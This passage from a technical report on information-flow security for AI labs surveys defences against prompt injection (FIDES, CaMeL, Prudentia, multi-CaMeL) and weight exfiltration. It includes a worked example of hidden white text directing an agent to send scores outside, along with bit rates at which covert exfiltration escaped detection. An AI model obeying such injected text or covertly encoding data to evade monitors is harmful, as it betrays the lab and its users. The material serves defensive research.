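Strict robust declassification would rule out a chat service, because the customer's prompt determines what the model reveals. Myers and colleagues met the same problem in the game Battleship, where each player has a secret grid of ships and the opponent picks which square to reveal. In their solution, the program endorses the opponent's choice, which amounts to declaring every choice acceptable, and then declassifies that one square. They call the resulting guarantee qualified robustness.

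The attacker must not control the endorsement either. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small formal language for AI agents in which a result stays untrusted if untrusted data led the program to endorse it.

A chat server could likewise endorse the prompt, run the model and declassify the reply. Nobody can read every reply before it is sent, so a program has to change the labels under a policy that the lab's security staff approved. The evidence for allowing these changes is that the program is running the approved code with the approved model.

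But "every choice is acceptable" is a much stronger claim for prompts than for Battleship squares. It is false if the model has memorised a private document and will recite it when somebody asks the right question. The endorsement lets the customer choose a question, but it shouldn't let text in the prompt start a privileged operation. Even in Battleship, revealing one square at a time only slows the leak, and a patient opponent eventually sees the whole board.

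### Counting the bits

Quantitative information flow measures how much a release reveals. As *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) explains, the leak is the observer's uncertainty about the secret before seeing the output, minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With Shannon entropy H, the usual measure of uncertainty in bits, a secret S and an output O:

leak = H(S) − H(S | O).

A random four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits of uncertainty. One guess at a login screen reveals about 0.0015 bits on average, because it nearly always rules out only one number. After 9,999 different guesses, the attacker knows the PIN. *Quantifying Information Leakage in Finite Order Deterministic Programs* (2010) points out that taint tracking often shows only whether information could leak, not how much.

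The same arithmetic applies to chat. If a model picks from 100,000 possible tokens, a 500-token reply can carry at most 500 × log₂ 100,000 bits, or about one kilobyte. About a billion such replies could therefore carry a one-terabyte checkpoint. A yes-or-no label is the same for the first reply and the billionth, so the lab has to keep a running total of the data sent out, which is the idea behind egress limits.

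An honest server stays far below that ceiling, which only a compromised server that chose every token to encode the weights would reach. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that data centres serving models often have to let hundreds of gigabytes through each day, so there is traffic to hide the weights in. It proposes checking how likely the model was to produce the tokens the server sent, which limits how much a server can hide in them.

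*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) tested a check of this type on four models. Some attacks that carried a few hundredths of a bit per token escaped detection for 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, a 500-token response carries 15 bits, so a thief would need more than 500 billion responses to extract the terabyte checkpoint but only 18 to extract a 256-bit encryption key.

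Bit counts can mislead because they are averages. A program that prints a 1,000-bit key if the key ends in three zero bits, and otherwise prints "no", leaks about 125 bits on average. A program that always prints the last 200 bits leaks more by this measure, but the attacker must still guess the other 800, while the first program reveals the entire key one time in eight. Other entropy measures can reverse the ranking, so a lab has to choose one that fits the attack it is worried about.

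The number of bits also doesn't measure how useful the information is. A competitor could train its own model on the replies of a lab's model and get a similar one without recovering any weights. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list model outputs among the assets to protect.

### Sharing gradients between sites

A training program uses a batch of data to compute a gradient, which is a list of small adjustments to the weights. Two data centres training one model together exchange gradients to keep their copies the same.

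If the lab trusts both sites equally, the gradients can stay labeled secret when they arrive. The only declassification is the encryption step, because the encrypted gradients may cross a network that outsiders can tap. The security team could approve this step once, on evidence that the encryption is sound and only the other site holds the key.

The decision is much harder if a partner without clearance for the weights runs the other site. Anyone with the starting checkpoint and every later update can reconstruct the finished model. A small bit budget would not help, because a full gradient contains one number for every weight.

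The receiving site also has to endorse what arrives, because a compromised site could send gradients that train a backdoor into the model. The best evidence would be an attestation, a signed statement from the sending machines about which code they are running. This shows that the approved program computed the gradients, but not that the training data was clean.

Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping each weight enclave (a group of isolated machines that handle unencrypted weights) inside a single facility and using encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves. As a speculative example, they suggest exchanging gradients this way once a day, but they concede that training across distant sites may be infeasible under their rules.

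### Accepting a scraped dataset

A scraped corpus is already public, so the lab only has to decide whether to endorse it. Sabelfeld and Sands think their four questions also apply to endorsement, and as an answer to "when" they suggest trusting data only after verifying its digital signature. A signature shows who sent the data, not whether it is harmless. The check works for a known supplier, but strangers' web pages are rarely signed.

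The lab's data team would have to relabel the corpus on weaker evidence, such as where the pages came from and whether automated screening flagged them. Thiergart and colleagues call robust detection of malicious content an open research problem, and spot checks don't solve it. Suppose a corpus of 100 million pages contains 250 malicious ones, the number that was enough in the Anthropic experiment described earlier. A reviewer who reads 10,000 pages at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one.

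Sabelfeld and Sands also propose robust endorsement, the principle that untrusted data should not influence the decision to endorse. A lab that uses a language model to screen web pages could easily break this rule, because a page may contain text that causes the model to approve it.

A lab could limit the damage by labelling the corpus "screened" instead of "trusted", with trusted ⊑ screened ⊑ untrusted. A training run would accept screened text as training data but not as configuration. The resulting model would also be labelled "screened", and the lab could let it answer customers but not authorise privileged operations.

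Endorsement also has a confidentiality condition, which Cecchetti and colleagues call transparent endorsement: a program may endorse data only if its supplier could have read it. In their example of a sealed-bid auction, Bob can't read Alice's bid, but a flawed system lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one", so he always wins at the lowest possible price. The auctioneer wrongly endorses this as Bob's own choice, though it contains information Bob never had. A lab would make the same mistake if it ran a contractor's annotation script on a machine that held the answer key, because the script could copy the key and the lab would accept the copied answers as independent work.

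### Asking a person

A lab can review its relabelling code in advance or ask somebody to decide each time. Kanniwadi and Myers give good grounds for advance review. They proved, with a computer checking the proof, a limit on attacks against any program that passes their static checks. An attacker who can read every public variable and alter every untrusted one can achieve no more than an attacker who can only supply values to the endorse statements and read the results of the declassify statements. Reviewers of such a program can therefore concentrate on those statements. The proof covers a small programming language, not the Python and GPU code that labs run, but it is a strong argument for keeping relabelling points few and simple.

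Sabelfeld and Sands leave "why" out of their questions about releasing information because the system's designers decide the reason for a release, and it isn't something in the code. With an AI agent, the reason may not exist until a user asks for something. Some decisions therefore can't be made in advance, so many agents stop and ask for approval.

Human approval is a form of relabelling. A user who lets an agent email a secret file is declassifying it for that recipient, and a user who approves a command that the agent found on a web page is endorsing the command. The robustness rules apply here too, because if the agent reads a malicious page and then writes the summary on the approval screen, the page's author can influence the decision. A trusted program should instead fill in the screen with the exact recipient and contents.

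People also stop reading approval prompts. Costa and colleagues warn that these prompts cause confirmation fatigue and leave users open to social engineering, meaning manipulation by an attacker. Their system, FIDES, avoids some prompts by relabelling certain data according to its type. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an agent meant to ask users better questions. If an untrusted email contains a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a privileged operation, an agent that reads it would need ten approvals. Prudentia can instead ask the user to endorse the email once and then do all ten.

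On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, Prudentia reduced human interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. This figure covers tasks the agent completed with no attack under way and assumes the user would approve each request, so it does not measure how often people notice an attack. A single endorsement also makes more depend on one decision. If the user overlooks a malicious eleventh item, the agent can carry it out without asking again.

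Kolluri and colleagues left a matching option for declassification out of Prudentia because whether to release private data depends too much on the situation. Prudentia's users approve individual actions instead. *Agent libOS* (2026) narrows such approvals further. Each approval works once, for one agent, one destination and one exact set of contents, so a tired user can't accidentally grant a standing permission. *Agent libOS* doesn't control what the recipient does with the data afterward.

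*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) proposes replacing the person with a second language model, which compares the proposed output with the protected records and allows the release only if it finds no connection, so an attacker who fools this model gets the data. *Agent libOS* lets classifiers block a release or refer it to a person, but never authorise one, so fooling a classifier doesn't by itself release anything.

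Thiergart and colleagues require two authorised people, at least one from the highest clearance tier, to approve operations on the most sensitive weights. This protects against a single corrupt or careless insider, but it doubles the number of approvals. A lab could sustain that for exporting a checkpoint, but not for every file an agent tries to send.

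## Keeping untrusted data away from an agent's privileged operations

A language model reads the user's request, the developer's instructions and the text of a web page as one sequence of tokens, and nothing forces it to ignore instructions in the web page. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection. In direct injection, the attacker writes part of the agent's input, as the MathGPT user did. In indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or document and waits for an agent to retrieve them.

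The harm depends on what else the agent can do. A chatbot that only reads web pages can give its user a bad answer. An agent that loads checkpoints but reads only the lab's own files gives outsiders no obvious way to feed it instructions. Kim and colleagues treat untrusted input, access to sensitive data and the power to act as separate design features that each add risk. A research agent that browses the web, reads checkpoints and starts jobs has all three, so text on an outsider's web page could lead it to find sensitive data and send it out.

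Developers train models to resist injected instructions and add filters to catch them. This helps, but Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which attacks bypassed a combination of two such defences in every attempt, and twelve others about as easily. Because an attacker can still fool the model, the systems below limit what a fooled model can do.

### A research agent and a web page

Suppose a researcher gives an agent this request: "Compare the results on this web page with checkpoint 0412's. Start our coding evaluation on the checkpoint, and send the comparison to the evaluation team." The agent has four tools, meaning functions it can ask the surrounding program to run. The lab sets these rules:

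| Tool | Label of the result | When the program allows the call |
|---|---|---|
| `read_scores` | secret, trusted | The decision to call it is trusted |
| `fetch_page` | public, untrusted | The web address contains no secret data |
| `start_evaluation` | secret, trusted | The decision, checkpoint and choice of evaluation are trusted |
| `send` | none | The decision and recipient are trusted, and the recipient may read the message |

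`fetch_page` needs a rule because the site's owner sees every URL the agent requests, and an agent could put a secret score in a URL. The page in this example also has a line of white text on a white background, containing an instruction for any AI agent to start a different job and send the checkpoint's scores to an outside address.

### One label for the whole conversation

Costa and colleagues begin with a simple labelled agent. Its planner, the part that chooses the next step, sends the conversation so far to a language model. The model either answers or proposes a tool call. If the call satisfies the policy, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again.

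The program labels the conversation with the join of all its messages' labels. It gives the same label to whatever the model writes next, because any of the messages may have influenced the reply. Researchers have tried to track this influence more finely. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any data the tool may have read.

The researcher's request is public and trusted. If the agent fetches the page first, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the program blocks it from reading the scores, starting the evaluation or sending a message. This stops the attack, but the program would block the same calls if the page were harmless. If the agent reads the scores first, the conversation becomes secret. The model's next output, including the web address, is then secret too, so the program blocks the fetch. The agent can start the evaluation before doing anything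 else, but it can't make the comparison in either order.

A looser rule would help, such as the one from Kolluri and colleagues, which allows an outgoing call if either the decision to make it was trusted or every recipient may read the data. The agent could then read the scores, start the evaluation, fetch the page and message the team, in that order, but it would have to choose this order without being told that the order matters.

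### FIDES hides data from the planner

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' full system, avoids most of this by withholding data that the planner's model doesn't need. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the conversation's, the program stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation keeps its old label. The model can pass the name to another tool, and the program fills in the contents just before the call.

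When the agent has to process hidden text, it calls a quarantined model, a separate language model with no tools. The request now goes like this:

```
1  read_scores("0412")                     -> #scores
2  fetch_page(address)                     -> #page
3  ask_quarantined("Compare these",
                   #scores, #page)         -> #comparison
4  start_evaluation("0412", "coding")
5  send("evaluation team", #comparison)
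```

The comparison on line 3 is secret and untrusted, because it depends on both the scores and the page. The program still allows line 4, because the decision to run it and both arguments came from the researcher's request. It allows line 5 because the planner chose the recipient without seeing the page, and the evaluation team may read secret scores. The white text reaches only the quarantined model, which can write a misleading comparison but can't start a job or choose a recipient.

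If the researcher says, "Start the evaluation only if the page reports a higher score than ours," the planner needs to learn something from the page. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's output to yes or no. The software that generates the output enforces this, so the quarantined model can't add instructions. FIDES records the answer's type in its label, and the lab can write a policy that accepts an untrusted yes or no for `start_evaluation`. The page's author can still make the evaluation run by publishing a false score, but the yes-or-no answer limits their influence to one bit.

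A choice from a fixed list works the same way. If the lab lets the page influence which of eight approved evaluations runs, the page's author controls at most three bits. This exception doesn't cover free text, so the program refuses to start a job from the page's description of it. The planner may open a variable and read it in full, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, as in the simple agent.

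### Does the model enforce the rules in FIDES?

In Costa and colleagues' algorithm for FIDES, the model proposes a call, and ordinary program code then checks the call's labels and aborts if they violate the policy. A confused model can propose a harmful call or open a variable unnecessarily, but it can't skip the check or remove a label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, which presents a competing system called FLOWSEAL, wrongly objects that the language model carries out all of FIDES's policy enforcement, which would let an attacker get past the policy by confusing the model.

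The objection applies more to FLOWSEAL itself. Its code intercepts every outgoing call, but a second language model still decides whether to release data. FLOWSEAL's confidentiality theorem explicitly excludes cases where that model wrongly outputs "safe". The FLOWSEAL experiments did not include FIDES, and prompt injection was outside their scope.

The attacks they did cover still matter to a lab because they look like ordinary work. In one, an outsider shares a list of true and false records and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but the entries it leaves show which records are true. This attack and two others extracted 44% to 76% of the sensitive items from an agent whose only defence was a carefully written prompt. FLOWSEAL kept leaks to 3.3% or less across its tests. FIDES could also block such edits if the agent's knowledge of the real records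 carried a secret label and the policy considered who could read the list.

### CaMeL writes the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also separates a privileged planning model from a quarantined one. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its main difference: the planning model writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python before any tool runs. It sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no data. For the researcher's request, it might write:

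```
1  ours = read_scores("0412")
2  page = fetch_page(address)
3  report = ask_quarantined("Compare these", ours, page)
4  start_evaluation("0412", "coding")
5  send("evaluation team", report)
```

An interpreter runs this program and records where each value came from (its sources) and who may see it (its readers).

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `ours` | The lab's checkpoint store | Evaluation team |
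| `page` | The website | Anyone |
| `report` | The checkpoint store and the website | Evaluation team |
| `"coding"` | The researcher's request | Anyone |

Before each tool call, a policy function checks these records and allows or blocks the call. Line 4 passes because its arguments came from the request. Line 5 passes because the evaluation team is allowed to read the report.

Fixing the plan in advance would not be enough by itself. Suppose the researcher asks the agent to run the evaluation that the page recommends. The planning model could reasonably write a program that extracts a name from the page and passes it to `start_evaluation`. The attacker would then control the argument without having changed the plan. CaMeL's policy can block the call because the name came from the website.

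The plan can also contain a branch, such as "if the page's score is higher, start the evaluation". The page then determines whether the evaluation starts, although it can't add a new branch. CaMeL's interpreter considers the condition when it checks a call inside a branch, so the lab can decide whether to allow calls that depend on the page in this way.

The systems would treat the main calls as follows under the lab's rules:

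| Call | Simple labelled agent | FIDES | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the evaluation the researcher named | Only before opening the page | Yes | Yes |
| Start it only if the page reports a higher score | No | If the policy accepts a yes-or-no answer | If the policy accepts an untrusted condition |
| Start any job the page describes | No | No | No |
| Send the comparison to the evaluation team | No | Yes | Yes |
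| Send the scores to an address on the page | No | No | No |

### Results on AgentDojo

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and attacks that plant instructions in data the agent reads. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Without policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and concluded that none was a real violation.

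This result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted whenever at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A lab does not know in advance where attackers will put their instructions.

The checks also stopped agents from doing legitimate work. With no attack under way, the agents using GPT-4o completed these percentages of tasks:

| | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
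|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same enforcement, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse than the basic agent on travel tasks because the policy let the basic agent use many of the travel tools even after reading untrusted data, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. Many of its failures on other tasks were intentional. For instance, some banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. The tested version also left out the restricted yes-or-no outputs, so the results don't measure how well that exception works.

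CaMeL has a similar drawback. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on all 97 tasks without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and it completed 49. In 22 cases, both CaMeL and their own extension of it allowed the plan to run, but the plan didn't do what the user wanted.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on the 16 banking tasks, three times each. CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs without its policy checks and 18 with them. One injection succeeded in 240 attacked runs without the checks, and none succeeded in 231 with them. Keeping the page's text away from the planner therefore provided almost all of the protection against these attacks. The policies would matter more against an attacker who targets the arguments of a planned call.

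### Planning around the rules

Comparisons like these can make an unprotected agent look better than it is in practice, because many real agents ask the user to approve every call that changes something. Kolluri and colleagues therefore counted how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could finish without asking for approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential call finished 24.3% of them. Adding labels and policy checks raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

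Prudentia, an extension of FIDES, reached 59.1%. Unlike FIDES, which enforces its policies without showing them to the planner's model, Prudentia shows the model which tools have restrictions and what label the conversation has. Before it opens a variable, the model must explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it plans to make afterwards. In the research example, the planner's model could use this information to predict that reading the page would block `start_evaluation`, and use the quarantined model instead.

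Prudentia was also tested on WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Injected text diverted the basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and model. Prudentia blocked every attack and needed no approvals. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to choose its next step.

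### When one agent instructs another

Labs increasingly divide work among several agents. Suppose the research agent sends the instruction "Send this comparison to the evaluation team", followed by the comparison, to a second agent that has the `send` tool. The second agent treats everything it receives as its user's request, so text from the web page becomes a trusted instruction.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this boundary laundering. They demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, by planting an instruction in a database of job applicants. The database agent and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans. But the coordinator included a summary of the data in its request to a notification agent, which then added emailing an outside address to its own plan.

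Other set-ups have the same problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that protecting each agent separately can't guarantee a fixed plan for the whole hierarchy if any tool returns untrusted data. They assumed only that an agent can call a tool and use the result in its next call, which may be to another agent.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter refuses the request if the instruction depends on any tool's output. The variables can contain tool output and keep their records of sources and readers, but the receiving agent's planner can't read their contents. The research agent would have to write "Send the attached text to the evaluation team" and pass the comparison as a variable.

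Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL and multi-CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. Results varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any of these defences, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model tested. The experiment used no policies on the contents of tool calls, so it tested only whether attackers could change the plan.

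On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. The agents mostly failed because they had to commit to a plan before seeing the data. In some cases, an agent couldn't find the data it was asked for and returned something similar, and the next agent followed its plan anyway. A research agent could make the same mistake if the checkpoint store returned scores for checkpoint 0411 instead of 0412.

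### Checking the plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, software can inspect it before any tool runs. Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT turns the plan into a diagram of its possible steps and checks the diagram against rules about the order of those steps. A lab could require the agent to request approval before starting any evaluation, or to eventually close every job it opens. If a plan breaks a rule, CaMeLoT finds a sequence of steps that leads to the violation and prompts the planning model to fix the plan.

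CaMeL's normal policies check one call at a time, so they can't easily express rules like these. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans for a security team's agent, one for each of seven rules. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose most of the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the test shows what the extra check adds but not how often it would matter.

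Checking a plan before it runs also has limits. CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of CaMeL's 28 trust policies for AgentDojo's tools, but the other six depend on facts known only when the agent runs. For example, the list of people who can open a shared file may change after the agent has made its plan. CaMeLoT leaves most rules about who may read data to CaMeL's run-time checks. CaMeLoT also assumes that a loop might run any number of times, so it can reject a safe plan.

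### What the proofs cover

FIDES guarantees only explicit secrecy, so the agent's choice of calls can still leak information. If the agent starts an evaluation only when the checkpoint scores below 60%, anyone who can see the job queue learns something about the score. Costa and colleagues rejected full noninterference as too restrictive because it would let the agent do almost nothing visible after reading a secret. Garby and colleagues credit FIDES with a noninterference theorem for its agent loop, but Costa and colleagues claim only explicit secrecy.

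CaMeL has no comparable theorem, and Garby and colleagues found two leaks in it. The first arises because CaMeL raises a variable's label only in the branch that runs, which is the flaw that Fenton's program exploits. The second comes from code that retries a failed plan outside the tracked interpreter. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can trigger many retries could extract the rest one bit at a time. Multi-CaMeL has the same branch flaw, but it doesn't retry failed plans.

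Garby and colleagues designed their LLMbda calculus to rule out such leaks. In this small language, every value and conversation with a model has a label. A program can copy or clear a conversation. It can also run code that the model writes, and that code inherits the conversation's label.

They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, whatever the model replies. Take two inputs that differ only in data an observer may not see. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the observer sees outcome q in each case. These may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish or the policy stops them. The theorem says there is a third set of probabilities ω, also adding up to at most 1, such that

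μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q.

If both runs always finish, μ₀ and μ₁ both equal ω, so the hidden data has no effect on what the observer sees. If a run might not finish, the hidden data can affect whether it does. The proof constructs ω by replacing every computation on hidden data with a dummy value. The altered program behaves identically on both inputs and finishes at least as often as the original.

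For integrity, the theorem means that changing the web page can't change the trusted outputs of a run, except by stopping the run. If `start_evaluation` accepts only trusted inputs, the page's author can't choose the job. This guarantee no longer holds if the program endorses data from the page. A second theorem shows that secrets remain protected whatever the attacker writes and whatever the program endorses. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs by computer, and the theorems cover the interpreter that actually runs the agent.

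They also used the language to build an agent called Randori, which writes and debugs its plan in a simulated environment before it touches real data, so error messages from real data can't influence the plan. With GPT-5.2 and enforcement on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL did with its own policies enforced. But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and its planning model may write endorsements into the plan in advance. Across three models, attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

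None of these theorems guarantees that the page's contents are true. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that tells the quarantined model to produce an empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person, as planned. Likewise, a web page with invented scores could make checkpoint 0412 look worse than its competitors, and the evaluation team would receive that comparison through a correctly chosen call. The lab could require the message itself to be trusted, but then the agent could never send a comparison based on a public web page.

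### From office tasks to a lab's machines

AgentDojo's agents send emails and pay bills. No experiment described here had an agent load a checkpoint or schedule a training job, so applying the results to a lab's infrastructure is an inference.

Information-flow tracking is most plausible for narrow tools such as `start_evaluation`. The lab can list what such a tool reads and changes, and the tool can pass the job to a weight enclave without giving the agent the weights. But coding agents usually work through a command line. A command might read any file on the machine, so a safe label for its output would have to cover every file the command could reach. A lab could run those commands on a machine with no checkpoints and require the agent to use narrow tools for privileged operations.

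The security assumptions also differ. Kolluri and colleagues, like FIDES and CaMeL, trust the user, the planning model and the tools. An employee's request to start a harmful job therefore counts as trusted, as does a harmful decision by a misaligned planning model. Rules about who may read the data would still stop the employee or the model from sending a checkpoint to an outsider, unless the policy waives those rules for trusted decisions.

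Research may also depend on untrusted data more than office work does. In AgentDojo, the agent had to read data before choosing its next tool call in about 5% of office tasks and 43% of messaging tasks. An agent that reads new papers and designs the next experiment would have to do this constantly. A fixed list of approved evaluations would cover some of that work, but someone would have to endorse any new experiment that came from an untrusted paper.

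## How a model mixes what it reads and what it was trained on

FIDES and CaMeL control which data a planning model reads. Both systems label a model's output with the join of all its inputs' labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label tracking through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, a system can only assume the output depends on every input.

This assumption follows from how the models work. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and updates it layer by layer by mixing in a weighted average of the earlier tokens. In the standard design, no token's share of that average is exactly zero, so every earlier token can affect the next one. Training mixes data even more thoroughly. Each batch adjusts nearly all the weights, and the training program computes the next adjustment from the new weights, so one example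 can affect everything afterwards.

The safe label for an answer is therefore the join of the labels on everything in the prompt, and the safe label for a checkpoint is the join of the labels on everything used in the training run. Both over-taint badly. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs from real application code, each made up of an input to a language model's prompt and a sink that used the model's output. The input propagated to the sink in only 110 pairs, so a rule that taints everything would raise a false alarm on the other 243 (69%).

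### Answering again with fewer documents

Suppose a researcher asks an agent what batch size the lab used in an old training run. The agent finds the lab's log and a forum post that repeats the figure. Because the post is untrusted, joining the two sources' labels makes the answer untrusted, even though the model could have answered from the trusted log alone.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, built a wrapper that checks for this:

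1. The model writes an answer y using the full set of documents, C.
2. The program picks a less restrictive label and keeps only the documents C′ that this label covers. It then computes how likely the model would have been to write y from C′.
3. If y is nearly as likely as before, the program accepts the new label.
4. The model answers again from C′ alone, and the program returns this second answer with the new label.

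The program measures "nearly as likely" with perplexity, the model's average uncertainty per token. A perplexity of 5 means the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. The program accepts the new label if

perplexity(y | C′) − perplexity(y | C) ≤ λ,

where λ is a tolerance that somebody has to set. The program searches over labels and not over sets of documents, which saves a lot of work. Fourteen documents have 16,384 subsets, but if the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the program needs just one comparison.

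Step 4 provides the security because the model that writes the final answer never sees a malicious forum post, even if the post causes an error in the comparison in step 2. If the program wrongly drops a document, the answer may lack a needed fact, but its text still comes only from documents that the label covers.

The label can leak information, though, because the program consults all the documents when it decides whether to lower the label. Suppose the lab's log is secret, and an outsider publishes a guess at the batch size and then asks the agent about it. If the guess is right, the public page alone makes the original answer likely, so the program releases an answer, but if the guess is wrong, the program may keep the secret label and withhold the answer. Either way, the outsider learns something about the log. The lab could prevent this by answering outsiders only from public documents,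 but then it wouldn't need the comparison.

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the wrapper with Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They used 64 questions about invented people's identity numbers and birth dates, with 14 documents for each question. With the smaller model, the wrapper found exactly the right labels 86% of the time. Asking that model which documents it had used worked 2% of the time, and asking a model ten times larger worked 13% of the time.

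News articles were harder. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write 3,465 questions about pairs of articles, one trusted and one not, and 647 of the questions didn't need the untrusted article. The wrapper improved the label on 57% of those with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. About a fifth of all the answers whose label it improved had needed the article it dropped. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested 40 handwritten agent conversations and report a more permissive label than the baseline's in over 85% of cases. That figure presumably covers only 20 of the conversations, because the other half left no room for improvement. The results also depended heavily on λ, which a lab would have to tune without knowing the right labels.

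### Measuring influence with derivatives

Geometric Information Flow (*GIF*; Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a measure of how much the model's next token reveals about a small random change to part of the prompt. The method adds random noise U with variance τ to the embeddings of a span of the prompt, such as one sentence from a web page, and the model then produces a token Y. The flow from the span to the token is the mutual information I(U; Y). This is the earlier leak formula, H(S) − H(S | O), with the noise as the secret S and the token as the output O.

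An exact calculation would have to average the model's behaviour over all possible noise. GIF approximates it from three matrices:

- J gives the change in the model's final internal state when the span's embeddings change slightly.
- W turns that state into a score for each possible token.
- F = diag(p) − ppᵀ gives the effect of a change in the scores on the token probabilities p.

Together they form M = JᵀWᵀFWJ, and the measure is

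GIF = ½ log det(I + τM).

A span gets a high value if small changes to it would noticeably shift the probabilities of the next token. Štorek and colleagues proved that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0,

where o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ. Their proof compares each noisy output with the model's original output instead of with the average noisy output, which can only make the total larger. For small τ that total is close to τ/2 times the trace of M (the sum of its diagonal entries), and so is GIF. They checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

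In GIF's main example, an applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and a hiring agent recommends the applicant at a salary of $200,000. GIF attributes 82 bits of the recommendation to the hidden instruction, 27 to the employer's criteria and 16 to everything else. The absolute numbers depend on the choice of τ, so the ranking is more informative.

The theorem covers only very small changes, which is a serious restriction because an attacker replaces whole sentences. Suppose a web page influences a choice between two tokens, "yes" and "no", and p is the probability of "yes". F then contributes a factor of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if the model is undecided and about one in a million if the page has made it 99.9999% certain. With the same J and W, M is about 250,000 times smaller in the second case, even though deleting the page might reverse the answer. A low M therefore doesn't prove that a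 span had little influence.

Štorek and colleagues somewhat overstate this point. In one of their cases, an agent turned a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment and left out a home address. GIF gave the address a flow of zero, which they describe as certifying zero flow. But the theorem supports only the claim that tiny changes to the address's embeddings would have had no first-order effect on the comment.

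GIF still picks out suspicious text fairly well in practice. The researchers recorded runs by six open models on two prompt-injection benchmarks, AgentDojo and MSB, and on AgentDAM, which tests whether web agents leak private data. For each tool call, they took the 50 most influential prompt tokens and measured what share belonged to the injected text or the private data. The table shows how often a run with a violation had a higher share than a run without one, where 0.5 is chance.

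| | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Plain gradient | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention (RTBAS) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The plain gradient method, which measures only a token's effect on the score of the word the model chose, did almost as well as GIF. GIF's extra mathematics therefore provides a theorem but improves detection little at this setting. RTBAS, an earlier labelling system that estimates influence from each token's share in the model's weighted averages, was much worse at finding privacy leaks. All three results come from a test in which the malicious or private tokens were known in advance, information a lab would not have.

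For practical use, Štorek and colleagues highlight the one to three most influential spans and ask a second language model whether to allow the action. Across the models they tried, this method scored 0.97 to 1.22 times as high as the same model did when given the whole history. With one highlighted span, it used about a third as many tokens on the two injection benchmarks. However, the second model also reads the attacker's text, so it can be fooled too.

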